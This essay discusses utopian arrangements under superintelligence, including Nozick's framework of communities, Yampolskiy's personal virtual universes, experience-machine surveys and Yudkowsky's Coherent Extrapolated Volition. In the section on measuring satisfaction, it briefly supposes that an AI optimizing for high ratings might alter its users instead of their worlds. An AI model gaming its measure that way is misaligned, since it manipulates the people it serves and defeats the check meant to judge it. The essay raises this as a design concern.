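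Most Amish people who stay in their communities may like the life, which offers close families and useful work. Or they may stay because they have an eighth-grade education and everyone they love is there. The strictest groups tend to keep the largest share of their young people, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, since a strict upbringing could make people more attached to the community or less able to live outside it. Abundance would make the evidence clearer, because nobody would need qualifications to live comfortably elsewhere. If 85 per cent still stayed, it would be more plausible that they wanted to.

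In 1980, writing partly about the *Yoder* case, the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a "right to an open future". No upbringing can keep every future open. A girl who grows up among English-speaking sceptics will probably never feel fully at home in a Hasidic community, however much she later studies. A more realistic standard would be that every child learns that other ways of life exist, can reach them as an adult, and can then catch up on what she missed. AI teachers would help a lot with the catching up.

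Alexander and Tegmark both make some education about other communities compulsory. Nozick also thought children had to learn about the alternatives, although he saw that a strict community might not want them to know about a place of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away. Alexander wants the class to give a "basic non-brainwashed view of the world", but a devout community and its neighbours disagree about what that view is. Whoever writes the lessons will therefore have a lot of influence over which communities shrink. Despite this drawback, the class seems justified, because without it parents could commit their children to a way of life that nobody could impose on an adult.

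A class would be useless for children whose creators designed them never to want to leave. If founders can make digital minds, the central enforcer would need something like Nozick's rule against cheating, applied to real people. That rule would be hard to state precisely, because ordinary parents also hope their children will share their faith and do a good deal to bring that about.

### People who want to stay human

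Like the Amish, Yudkowsky's "pedestrians" would choose to live without new technology that their neighbours use. The Amish have done well, growing from about 5,000 people in North America in 1900 to about 400,000 now.

They have also had large families. If couples have f children on average and a fraction r of the children stay, the community's size changes by a factor of rf/2 in each generation. With six children per couple and 85 per cent staying, that factor is 2.55. With two children it is 0.85, and after ten generations the community is less than a fifth of its original size. Pedestrians could not average six children per couple for long without filling the Earth. Their neighbours would also offer much more than cars and telephones. If young people could avoid ageing and death by leaving, far fewer than 85 per cent might stay, and the Earth could slowly empty without anyone being forced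 to leave.

Converts might make up for some of these losses. People who had uploaded might want to come back, and a superintelligence could perhaps give them biological bodies. But someone who had spent a century thinking a thousand times faster than a human might not enjoy village life unless she gave up much of what she had become.

Enhanced people would give up very little by leaving unenhanced people in peace on Earth, since the planet receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. But unenhanced people could not defend themselves against enhanced neighbours, or even be sure of understanding a contract with one. They would therefore depend on an enforcer to protect them and on a rule forbidding them to sell the last of their land.

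What they could keep also depends on what they valued about being human. A man who wants to farm, marry, grow old and die among people like himself could do all of that. A mathematician who wants to prove what no one has ever proved could succeed only where her enhanced neighbours had missed something. Even if she stayed as she was, human beings would no longer be the best mathematicians. Nozick's point about communities that change applies to her, because her surroundings changed even though she never moved. Giving the pedestrians the Earth would be some compensation, but it would not make up for that loss.

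Their children raise the *Yoder* problem again. Some enhancements might work only if doctors began them before birth. Parents who refused one would be deciding permanently for the child, and so would parents who accepted, because an enhanced child could never experience growing up as an ordinary human. A superintelligence might solve this by developing versions that adults could choose for themselves.

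### Spillovers, and goods that need everyone

Some of the effects communities have on each other are fairly easy to regulate. UniGov can measure carbon emissions and block unwanted broadcasts, but it can't do much about a community that affects its neighbours only by attracting their members. This is the only way associations affect each other in Nozick's imagined worlds, and it can do serious harm. For example, Orthodox Jews need ten men for certain prayers. If a remote village has exactly ten and one leaves, the other nine can't say those prayers unless another man joins them.

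Bader uses a case like this to argue against the view that the framework is simply the best way to get as many people as possible into the community they think best. If that were the aim, someone ought to force the tenth man to stay, because nine people would then have what they wanted and only one would not. Nozick has to appeal to the man's rights to explain why nobody may force him. In practice, AI might find another man somewhere who would be glad to join the other nine.

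Other people want something from the whole of humanity. Nozick describes those who would like everybody to feel affection for everybody else, or to work together on one great task. Under the framework they may recruit volunteers, but they may not make anyone join. He calls utopians "existential" if they want their kind of community to exist but don't need everyone to adopt it, "missionary" if they want to persuade everyone to adopt it, and "imperialistic" if they would use force. The framework can satisfy the existential utopians completely. Missionaries would get what they want only if everyone agreed with them, and imperialists would oppose the framework as long as anyone disagreed with them.

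Fowler, in *Stability and Utopia*, found nothing in Nozick's theory that was both new and good. Bader quotes his objection that the framework forces its own ideals on the communities inside it. Bader grants this, but replies that any overall arrangement does the same to people who would prefer a different one. He defends Nozick's framework because it counts only people's preferences about the community they live in. Those preferences could in principle all be satisfied, whereas two groups who each want to convert the world can't both succeed.

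That is a good reason for ignoring a man's wish that his neighbours would pray correctly. But the wish that people in the next community would stop beating their children is also a preference about somebody else's community, and UniGov's laws on raising children act on it. Any version of the framework that protects children therefore needs a rule for which of these preferences to count. One rule would be to count them when someone in the other community is suffering harm she did not agree to. This would cover the worst cases, although people disagree about what counts as harm.

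Some goods depend on what everyone does, even though nobody would suffer without them. For example, people who stayed on Earth might like to keep seeing Jupiter in the night sky. But Jupiter contains more than two thirds of the mass of all the planets, so others may want to use it as raw material. A single community with enough machinery could take it apart, even if all the others promised to leave it alone.

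## A virtual world for each person

People who disagree about whether to take Jupiter apart could each have their own Jupiter if they lived in simulated worlds. In *Personal Universes* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed that a superintelligent AI should give every person a simulated world and keep adjusting it to suit that person's values.

Yampolskiy was trying to solve a problem in AI safety. To align an AI with humanity, its builders would have to learn what each person values, merge those values in a way everyone can accept, and then make an AI that acts on the result. He assumes that somebody will find a way to learn people's values, including what they would want if they knew more and thought faster. He considers merging the hardest part, and doubts that anyone could do it without sacrificing some people's interests. Giving each person a separate virtual world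 would remove the need to merge their values.

### What merging involves

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chen have to share one world, and an AI offers them a village, a city or a wilderness.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Village | City | Wilderness |
| Ben | City | Wilderness | Village |
| Chen | Wilderness | Village | City |

Ana and Chen prefer the village to the city, Ana and Ben prefer the city to the wilderness, and Ben and Chen prefer the wilderness to the village. Whichever the AI picks, two of the three would rather have something else. The majority's preferences are circular even though each person's ranking is consistent, a possibility the Marquis de Condorcet noticed in 1785.

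If the AI holds a vote between two of the options and then puts the winner up against the third, the option that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the world. If people vote between the village and the city first, the village wins and then loses to the wilderness. If they vote between the city and the wilderness first, the city wins and then loses to the village.

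If people ranked three options at random, about 6 per cent of groups of three and 9 per cent of very large groups would have a cycle like this. People do not rank things at random, and cycles seem to be uncommon in elections. But cycles become more likely as the number of options grows, and an AI that could build almost any kind of world would offer far more options than the handful of candidates usually found in an election.

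Changing the voting rule would not remove the difficulty. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can always give a consistent result and also meet three modest conditions. The rule must follow any preference that everyone shares, must not let one person decide everything, and must rank any two options without regard to what people think of a third.

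Arrow's proof covers rules that use only rankings. An AI that could read people's values might also measure how strongly they hold them. Suppose Ana gives the village 10 points, the city 4 and the wilderness 0. Ben gives the city 10, the wilderness 9 and the village 0. Chen gives the wilderness 10, the village 6 and the city 0. The rankings alone produce a cycle, but on points the wilderness wins with 19, against 16 for the village and 14 for the city. Adding the points makes sense only if a point represents the same strength of feeling for each person. If Ana feels everything twice as strongly as the others, her points should count double, and the village wins by 26 to 19. And if the wilderness does win, Ana has to live in the world she likes least. Personal universes avoid both problems, because each person gets their favorite world and nobody has to compare the strength of different people's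 feelings.

Part of the problem remains, because all three worlds run on computers in the same physical world. Majority voting is especially bad at dividing computing power. If the three start with equal shares, Ana and Ben can vote to take half each and leave Chen with nothing. Chen can then offer Ben 60 per cent and keep 40, after which Ana can offer Chen 60 per cent and keep 40. Every division loses to some other one, because two people can always gain by taking from the third. Still, a quarrel over computing power is easier to settle fairly than a quarrel over how to live, because an equal split is an obvious compromise that isn't available when one person wants a village and another wants a wilderness.

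Yampolskiy leaves the dividing to a superintelligence that would serve as an "operating system" for the physical world, and he admits that this part of his scheme needs more work. This would essentially be Yudkowsky's Sysop. People could live exactly as they liked in their own universes, but they would still depend on a ruler they could not remove.

### Living in one

A person could keep her body, which robots would look after while she was in her personal universe, or she could upload her mind. Yampolskiy thinks that an uploaded person would be easier to back up, upgrade or reset, but that someone who kept her biological brain would probably have a stronger claim to be the same person. Her universe could be whatever she truly wished. It might set her challenges that grew harder as she improved, as a good video game does. It would not have to be fair or free of suffering, and she could be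 a queen, a slave or a villain.

AI can already generate very simple worlds. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, turns a written description into an on-screen scene that a user can explore. It generates the scene as the user moves, at 24 frames a second, and keeps it consistent for a few minutes. When Google let subscribers try a version in January 2026, it limited each visit to 60 seconds. DeepMind said it had not yet worked out how to accurately simulate interactions between several independent characters. Yampolskiy's scheme, however, needs worlds that last for centuries, that people can touch and smell, and that have convincing inhabitants.

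He proposes several features that the physical world lacks, including an undo button for actions a user regrets. This button suits a universe in which nobody else is real, because the AI would have to reset everyone else along with the world. If a man insulted his wife at breakfast and reset the world to the night before, a real wife would lose that morning because of something he did.

Users could also visit one another's universes, perhaps playing a different character, and pick up new values, and their own universes would then adapt to those values. Two or more people could share a universe if they found a set of values that satisfied them all. It would fit each of them less well than a universe of their own, so Yampolskiy wants them to have the option of "divorce". Sharing a universe brings back the merging problem on a small scale, but no one can end up worse off than they would be alone.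 Divorce would be simpler than it is now in that each partner could keep a copy of the house, but it would be just as hard if they had a child.

Yampolskiy thinks users should probably forget that their world is simulated, to spare them solipsism syndrome, a feeling that nothing outside one's own mind is real. But forgetting would keep them from using other features he proposes. A woman who has forgotten won't know that she can press undo, visit a neighbour or ask for a divorce. The AI could restore her memory every ten years and ask whether she wanted to carry on, but learning that her last ten years were not what she had thought might distress her more than the prospect of the next reminder.

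### Sabotage, satisfaction and careless wishes

People with extreme preferences might try to stop others from living as they like, by hacking their universes or attacking the computers that run them. Yampolskiy expects the physical world to be easier to guard once most people have moved out of it. That may be true, but everyone who has moved out would depend on the same machines. He leaves their security to future work.

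He also sees it as an advantage that a failure of the AI running one universe would harm only that universe's inhabitants. But as with Yudkowsky's polises, a flaw in a design shared by every universe could ruin them all.

The AI would need a way to tell whether a universe suited its user. Yampolskiy warns that measures of satisfaction are notoriously hard to design and easy to abuse. He suggests asking users while they are inside, asking them again as they watch a recording of themselves from outside, letting them compare other universes, and asking other conscious beings for reviews. These methods could easily conflict, since a man might be blissful inside his universe and ashamed when he watched the recording. An AI optimizing for high ratings could also alter the user instead of the universe. Yampolskiy assumes a well-aligned AI that would not do this. As a precaution, he advises against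 making universes compete, since that could bring their superintelligences into conflict.

Until AIs are good at reading people's values, users might have to put their wishes into words. Yampolskiy quotes a wish for immortality, which he calls far from foolproof, from the Open-Source Wish Project, a defunct attempt to phrase common wishes so precisely that nothing could go wrong. The wish lets a man change his age to any age from one up by saying a set phrase five times, but if he chose to be one year old, he might have trouble saying the phrase to become older again. It also protects him from injuries that cause pain for more than ten days in a row, but would allow nine days of agony.

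He is inconsistent about privacy. He hopes that what happens in a personal universe will stay there, but he also describes users' decisions as a goldmine of data for assessing them and for improving AI.

### Better for everyone?

Yampolskiy claims that his scheme is strictly better for everyone, except people who want the AI to serve other people's values less well. The exception seems meant for tyrants and spiteful people. But the scheme can also make kind people worse off, as in the example of two sisters. The numbers measure how much each sister values each way of living.

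| | Together in the physical world | In her own universe | Alone in the physical world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 10 | 12 | 3 |
| Rosa | 10 | 8 | 3 |

Mia prefers a universe of her own, so she leaves the physical world. Her sister Rosa can no longer live with her there. Rosa rates having her own universe at 8 and staying behind without Mia at 3, so she leaves too. Although Rosa wishes Mia well, she ends up worse off than before anyone offered them universes. They could share a universe only if Mia gave up some of what she went there for.

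Many people may be in Rosa's position. In *There's No Place Like Home* (2019), the philosopher Dan Weijers described a machine that offers a far more enjoyable simulated life, with improved versions of the people you love but no real people. He asked 140 Americans whether entering it permanently would be best for them, and 42 per cent said yes. When he told another 101 that their family and friends had all entered machines of their own, 68 per cent said yes. The difference suggests that about a quarter of people would enter only if their family and friends had already done so. If personal universes became available, each departure might give somebody else a reason to go, including people who would have preferred that nobody went.

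Yampolskiy could reply that Rosa's universe would contain a sister who behaved exactly like Mia. Rosa might be content with this sister, especially if she forgot the difference, but she still wouldn't be living with Mia, which is what she wanted.

Other people care about things beyond their own surroundings. A marine biologist may want the coral reefs to recover even if she never sees them again. A physicist may want to know the laws of the actual universe, which a simulated one need not obey. Neither wants anyone else to get less of what they value. Both might still get what they want if someone looked after the physical world for them, but a perfect simulated reef would not be a substitute.

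The exception also fails to distinguish compassion from malice. Suppose a man uses his universe to torture minds that can suffer. A woman who wants to stop him wants the AI to serve his values less well, so Yampolskiy's claim excludes her along with the tyrants. It would be easier to defend the weaker claim that personal universes would be good for people who care mainly about their own surroundings, as long as they do not leave behind someone who needs them or mistreat anyone inside.

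### The other inhabitants

Most people would want company. Yampolskiy suggests that the other beings in a personal universe could be philosophical zombies, which behave like people but have no experiences.

If the inhabitants of a virtual world had experiences and plans for their lives, they would be persons, and the user could not treat them as scenery. A man who wanted to be king would need subjects, and the subjects would have values of their own. The AI would have to merge their values with his, which personal universes were supposed to make unnecessary. It could create subjects who loved being ruled, but they would be in the same position as the contented slaves whom Nozick excluded from his imagined worlds. If the king grew bored and had the AI switch off his universe, it would kill them all. If the subjects had no experiences, he would harm nobody, but he would be alone, even with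 a wife who seemed pleased to see him.

An AI might not be able to tell which kind of character it had made. Yudkowsky explained why in *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), with the example of an AI that only tries to predict what people will do. Astronomers predicted the path of Uranus by tracking a simplified Uranus and the other known planets, and their model was accurate enough that the remaining errors led them to Neptune. To predict a woman just as accurately, an AI might need to model her memories, fears and desires, and how they affect one another. If asked whether it was conscious, the model would say yes, for much the same reasons that she would. Yudkowsky thought a model this detailed might well be a person. An AI that tested millions of theories about her might then create millions of people and delete each one when its prediction turned out to be wrong.

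He wanted a test that would clear some programs as definitely not persons. It could make one kind of mistake but not the other.

| | Test result: "not a person" | Test result: "may be a person" |
|---|---|---|
| The program is a person | Must never happen | Correct |
| The program is not a person | Correct, and the AI may run it | A harmless mistake, but the AI may not run it |

A test that returned "may be a person" for everything would never make the forbidden mistake of classifying a person as a nonperson, but it would be useless. Yudkowsky admitted that he had nothing better than trivial tests like this.

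Behaviour can't show whether a model of a person is conscious, because a good model behaves like a person whether or not it feels anything. Simplifying the model doesn't obviously help either. Yudkowsky pointed out that a part labelled "abstract" still does something in the computation, and the whole may still be conscious. A test that ruled out consciousness in anything unable to form new memories would wrongly rule it out in some people with brain injuries, and a test must never class a conscious being as not conscious. Yudkowsky thought that a good test would not require a complete theory of consciousness, only enough of one to recognise some cases in which it is absent. He suspected that in practice nobody could develop that partial theory without working out the complete one.

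Simulated companions are a harder case than predictions. An AI can often predict what a crowd will do without modelling anyone in it closely, but a simulated husband has to convince his wife in every situation for as long as she lives. The more convincing he is, the less likely a cautious test is to clear him. A passer-by who says good morning needs only a few recorded sentences. Users might therefore be able to fill their streets with simulated strangers in good conscience, but not have simulated close friends.

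The AI could instead play all the characters itself, as an actor can play a grieving widow without grieving. If the AI was conscious, the user would have company, but it would be a single mind and not the friends she thought she had. And if the AI played one character in full detail for fifty years, rather than for an evening as an actor does, the performance might be the kind of model that worried Yudkowsky.

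People who are confident about consciousness reach opposite conclusions. Hutter believes that any sufficiently high intelligence is conscious, whether it runs on a brain or a computer, which would probably make every convincing companion a person. Someone who thinks that only living brains can be conscious would say that none of the characters are, but would also have to accept that an uploaded user is not conscious and that her universe contains nobody.

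As long as nobody knows whether detailed characters are persons, it would be safest to treat each one as a person unless a test has shown otherwise. If a million users each had a thousand such characters, even a 1 per cent chance that the characters were persons would mean a 1 per cent chance that a billion people were living at the mercy of their users. This precaution would rule out undoing events, creating obedient subjects and switching off a universe with such characters in it. Users who wanted close company would mostly have to find real people and share a universe with them on terms that suited everyone.

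### Does it matter whether the world is real?

In 1974 Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, thinking and feeling that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. He expected most people to refuse. He thought they want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them, and to be a certain kind of person, which somebody floating in a tank is not. He also thought they want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made. Many philosophers took these refusals as a decisive objection to hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it.

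A personal universe could be better than Nozick's experience machine, whose users choose their experiences in advance. The universe could respond to what its user decided to do, and some of its inhabitants could be real people, so someone might reasonably refuse the machine and accept the universe. But if the user has forgotten that her universe is simulated and nobody else in it is real, the two are very similar.

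Most people say they would refuse the machine. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports a survey in which 66 of 79 first-year students turned it down. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey of academic philosophers, about 77 per cent said they would not enter it and about 13 per cent said they would. Carrier, who blogs about philosophy, complains that Nozick described the machine so poorly that respondents may have been answering different questions.

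People might refuse to live in a virtual world for reasons that have little to do with valuing reality. They tend to prefer whatever they already have (status quo bias). Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, cites studies in which researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and then let them swap. Only about 10 per cent swapped, although about half should have received the item they liked less.

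Felipe De Brigard tested this explanation in 2010. He asked undergraduates who had never studied philosophy to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in a machine, and asked whether they would like to leave it. As The Chronicle of Higher Education reported, he told some of them nothing about their real lives, and told others that they were really inmates of a maximum-security prison in West Virginia or multimillionaire artists in Monaco. If people cared mainly about reality, most should have chosen to leave, at least for Monaco, but only half did.

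Weijers tried to remove the bias. He asked students to advise a stranger called Boris, who had just learned that he had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all of Boris's best experiences had happened in the machine. He had to choose one for good and would not remember choosing. A small majority thought the machine would be better for him.

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that Boris would be much happier in the machine, so the students might have cared about reality but cared more about happiness. He gave 81 people online a new version in which Boris would be equally happy either way. The table shows how many people chose reality in each experiment.

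| Situation | Chose reality |
|---|---|
| You may leave your present life for Nozick's machine | 84% |
| You learn that you are in a machine, and nothing about your real life | 54% |
| Your real life is in prison | 13% |
| Your real life is as a rich artist in Monaco | 50% |
| Boris would be much happier in the machine | 45% |
| Boris would be equally happy either way | 90% |

De Brigard had only 24 people in each group, so the difference between 54 and 50 per cent is a single person. Rowland points out that his results are also biased, because the machine was now the status quo. About half of the Monaco group chose to give up the only life they had known, which suggests that something besides habit was influencing them. Some may have been attracted by the money, but nobody had promised any to the group who learned nothing about their real lives. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025)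 still argues that status quo bias and fear of risk may explain why people refuse the machine.

Weijers's own figures suggest that status quo bias explains only part of the refusals. In his 2019 talk he split the 40-point difference between Nozick's machine and Boris's choice into three steps. Removing distractions from the story accounted for 16 points, choosing for a stranger for 12, and dividing Boris's past evenly between machine and reality for another 12. Only the last step changes the status quo alone. But choosing for a stranger also makes people's attachment to their own lives matter less, so the bias might explain 12 to 24 of the 40 points.

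Some of that attachment may not be a bias. The philosopher Basil Smith argued that De Brigard's subjects were reasonably attached to particular people and places that they would lose by leaving the machine. Preferring your own daughter to a more talented child is not odd in the way that preferring a mug because you happened to receive it is.

Rowland's result shows only that people give reality some weight. Critics complain that he offered no option for saying that both lives were equally good, although only one of the 73 people who chose reality wrote that it made no difference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* raises a better objection, that someone who is 99 per cent sure that reality doesn't matter should still choose it if they lose nothing by doing so. Together, the experiments suggest that most people value reality, but that about half would give it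 up for a much happier life.

According to the encyclopedia, about a third of the people who refused the machine in Weijers's survey ignored the rules of the thought experiment, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. In a study by the philosopher Guido Löhr, one philosopher answered that they could not ignore their husband and son, although Nozick had told readers to set such duties aside. These answers make it harder to test hedonism, but they are good reasons for someone deciding whether to enter a personal universe, since real machines break down and a real family would miss the person who left.

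David Chalmers questions whether people in a virtual world have lost touch with reality. In *The Virtual and the Real* (2017) and the book *Reality+* (2022), he argues that virtual objects are real objects made of data. A virtual tree exists in the computer, affects other things there, and does not vanish when people stop believing in it. It is not a plant, but some virtual things do belong to the same kind as the originals. A virtual calculator, for example, is a calculator because it calculates. Chalmers also thinks that people can make real choices and real friends in a virtual world, and that life there could in principle be as good as life outside.

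The view that virtual objects are real is a good answer to someone who thinks that everything in a virtual world is an illusion, but it works best for worlds that people share. A woman who lives in a world built for her alone, and has forgotten that it is simulated, would be right to think that her house, her garden and the mountains exist. She might still be wrong to think that she has a husband who loves her, because a program that behaves lovingly may not love anyone, even though a program that calculates is a real calculator.

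## What people want and what they would want on reflection

A personal universe would suit its owner only if the AI knew what she wanted, and Yampolskiy assumed that somebody else would solve that problem. Yudkowsky (2004) introduced the problem in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. He asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B.

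Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A does what he asked without really helping him. Fred will be disappointed and wish he had chosen differently, and he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. These ways of describing the mistake agree here, but they can disagree in other cases. If an AI made Fred delight in empty boxes, he would feel no disappointment or regret, but he still wouldn't have the diamond he wanted.

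Yudkowsky uses "decision" for what Fred asks for and "volition" for what he wants in the deeper sense. Knowing Fred's volition doesn't settle how to help him. A friend could tell him where the diamond is, open both boxes and let him look, hand him box B, secretly move the diamond into box A, or let him choose wrongly so that he takes more care next time. Secretly moving the diamond gets it to Fred but leaves him believing he guessed right.

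The problem gets much harder if Fred is a hunter-gatherer and the question is what goals a superintelligence should have. He would need years of education to answer, and by then he might have given up many of his present beliefs. But some of his present wishes already bear on the question. He would not want a machine to turn the Solar System into paperclips, even though he may not know what a paperclip is.

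### The definition, clause by clause

Extrapolated volition is what a person would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the person they wish to be. Yudkowsky proposed that the first superintelligence should work this out for all of humanity and act on the wishes that people would then share. He called the result Coherent Extrapolated Volition, or CEV.

"Knew more" corrects mistakes of fact, like Fred's about the diamond. "Thought faster" also covers thinking better. Someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, find and prefer a simpler way that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear.

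The phrase "were more the people we wished we were" covers desires that people would rather not have. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts others. An AI that could look into Fred's mind finds that he simply hates Steve and made up the reason. It also finds that Fred thinks hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own. A less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so the killing is not part of his volition. The AI would be judging Fred by his own standard. But people often have several such standards, and if a man wishes he were both gentler and tougher, the AI has no clear direction to follow.

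The word "together" in "had grown up farther together" matters because nobody develops their values alone. People become kinder partly by living and arguing with one another, so the AI would have to predict how billions of people would influence each other as well as how each would change.

Two further clauses restrict what the AI may act on. It acts only where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges", so if the future depends on a decision humanity has not yet made, the AI keeps the options open and waits. It also acts only where people's wishes "cohere rather than interfere". In a clarification quoted on LessWrong's page on *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky says "coherent" means that the AI should ignore wishes that don't agree, not that he predicts people's wishes will agree. He did expect some to agree, because Gandhi and Martin Luther King both wished everyone well,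 whereas people who hate each other want opposite things.

The last two clauses apply to the procedure itself. "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" lets people exclude desires they don't want the AI to count, such as an addict's craving. "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" allows the AI to rewrite or replace the procedure if people would want that.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky described three things that should make the AI less willing to act. One is spread, which means unpredictability. If you have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, and the outcome depends on something nobody can foresee, the AI can't predict whether you will want one.

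A person's preferences are muddled when they contradict each other. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist describes someone who will prefer to be single if she marries and married if she stays single. More information won't help her, because she already knows this about herself.

Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. At a short distance, she would agree as soon as someone explained it. At a medium distance, she would need a long education before it seemed obvious. At a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible.

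The AI needs less agreement to forbid something than to steer people towards something. If people have a thousand possible futures, forbidding one leaves them 999, while steering them into one removes all the others, so a mistaken ban usually does less harm than a mistaken command. Yudkowsky imagines that our distant future selves will probably value cheesecake hugely, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

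It is not always clear whether an AI is forbidding something or steering people toward a particular future. Abolishing slavery forbids a practice, but it also steers everyone into a world without slaves. The amount of agreement needed for abolition would depend on how the AI counts the futures with slavery and those without it.

The strength of a wish matters as well as the number of people who share it. Yudkowsky says that a strong, unmuddled wish of 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak, muddled wish of 60 per cent. He gives no formula, but this could happen if a wish's weight were the percentage of people who hold it multiplied by its strength and its clarity, with clarity scored from 0 to 1. A wish held by 60 per cent with strength 1 and clarity 0.5 would have a weight of 30. A wish held by 10 per cent with strength 5 and clarity 1 would have a weight of 50 and prevail, but at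 strength 2 its weight would be only 20 and it would lose. The result depends on the scores for strength and clarity, and nobody knows how to measure either, or how to compare the strength of one person's feelings with another's.

These rules could also threaten the variety of societies that most writers on the subject hope for. If a passionate minority can obtain a ban, 10 per cent of humanity might stop everyone else from uploading their minds because they find it disgusting. Yudkowsky would reply that many such feelings would fade as people learned more, which may be true of some of them.

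He changed his mind about the rules within two days of writing them. If the starting procedure required compromise, people would have to compromise even on whether to drop that requirement, and a bad procedure might never be replaced. He decided that the rules belonged in a description of a good place to live, and that the starting procedure should include them only if they did not make the procedure hard to change. He left the old version in the paper to show that he was still working on the problem.

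### What the AI might do

Yudkowsky was so worried about people wasting time on what coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would produce that he charged them to argue about it on his mailing list. They had to give the Singularity Institute at least $10 for 48 hours of discussion.

Eliezer Yudkowsky guessed that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would give humanity emergency first aid and leave most decisions to people. It might also set a few background rules that worked like laws of nature and were simple enough for everyone to learn. He would drop ageing and death from the present rules. As people grew wiser, their votes would come to match what they would want on reflection, and ordinary voting could take over. CEV could therefore set common rules for many different societies without choosing how anyone lived in them. But it might not, because its purpose is to work out what arrangement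 people would want, and that could be another kind of AI, a constitution or nothing.

If people's wishes were too chaotic, the AI would have to shut down or call a programmer instead of guessing. The programmers might also appoint a Last Judge, who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Yudkowsky thought the programmers could switch the AI off before its final release but should never steer it. He would let them try about three starting procedures, because if they could choose freely among many, they would in effect be picking the future they liked best.

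The Last Judge would find it hard to decide how far to trust her own horror at a future. An American from 1800 who saw the year 2000 might be appalled by marriages between black and white people, and might think ending slavery was a mistake because it had led to them. Yudkowsky was sure that even a very good future would contain something that horrifies people now. The judge would block moral progress if she refused everything that horrified her, but she would be a weak safeguard if she trusted the AI over her own reaction.

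### Whether one informed self exists

Philosophers had already debated a version of this idea for individuals. Full-information accounts hold that what is good for you is what you would want for yourself if you knew everything relevant. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, called them "Ideal Advisor" theories, because your informed self advises you. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that such accounts are unworkable.

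To compare two lives properly, the adviser has to know what each is like from the inside. A girl might, for example, become an Amish farmer or an airline pilot. If her adviser lives as a pilot and then as a farmer, the adviser will remember flying while she milks the cows, so she will never learn what the farm is like for someone who has always lived there. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she will experience each as someone living it does, but she may prefer whichever life she is living. Restoring all her memories won't make her a neutral judge, because nobody who remembers both lives sees either of them as the person living it did. Sobel concluded that the limits these accounts remove help make people able to value things as they do.

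The LessWrong post *Against utilitarianism* replies that this argument requires an adviser who never makes a mistake. No one asks that of other ways of making decisions, and an adviser who is usually right would still be useful. A commenter there adds that if well-informed versions of a person recommend different lives, those lives may be incomparable. This suits CEV well, because the AI acts only where the versions agree. The girl would choose for herself, and the AI would merely warn her about a life that every version of her regretted.

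The objection is also weaker if CEV is a way of finding out what is good for people rather than a definition of it, a distinction raised in the discussion of *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. An investigator can still learn something from different versions of the girl when they disagree, as with witnesses.

If what is good for a person depends on what she wants, it is not obvious why anyone should improve her before asking her. *Against utilitarianism* describes how the philosopher David Enoch raised this problem in 2005 with the example of a watch. People keep a watch charged so that it shows the right time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If whatever it showed were automatically the right time, charging it would be pointless.

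A partial answer is that better information often serves a wish the person already has. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, mentions a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. If she wants a happy marriage, telling her so helps her by her own standard, just as telling Fred about box B helps him. This answer fails when reflection gives people new aims instead of better ways to reach the old ones.

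### The order of reflection

The result may also depend on which improvement comes first. A devout man might wish he were both more loyal to his church and more open-minded. If the AI extrapolates his loyalty first, he will refuse to listen to arguments against his faith and become steadily more devout. If it starts with his open-mindedness, he will listen and may leave the church. Each version of him would approve of how he had changed.

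Yudkowsky saw that the AI has to start from your present idea of wisdom, not the one you would have if you were wiser. It has to work out who you would become by that standard, then ask that person what counts as wise. Different starting procedures might lead to different results, each best by its own standard. He accepted this as long as every result was a good place to live. If one order of extrapolation produced no agreement, he would let the AI try another, then give up if that failed too.

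*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* proposes simulating many versions of a person, with different starting ages and paths of development, and letting some of them vote and trade in a kind of parliament. A person's loyal and open-minded versions would then both have a say. But the versions could get stuck in a voting cycle, as separate people can, and someone would have to decide which versions got seats.

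### Disagreement that remains

Even if reflection led each person to one answer, different people might reach different answers. The philosopher Michael Smith thought there was reason to expect the desires of fully rational people to converge. Sobel (1999) replied in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* that Smith had not given an adequate reason. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) challenges the underlying idea that reflection brings people closer to something "true and deep" that was there all along.

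CEV can work despite a lot of disagreement, because people need to agree only on what the AI does. Yudkowsky imagined al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and fear making a mistake. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew building one. He would ignore advice to follow the Qur'an, so they need advice general enough to save anyone from a basic error, including themselves. They settle on extrapolating everybody's wishes.

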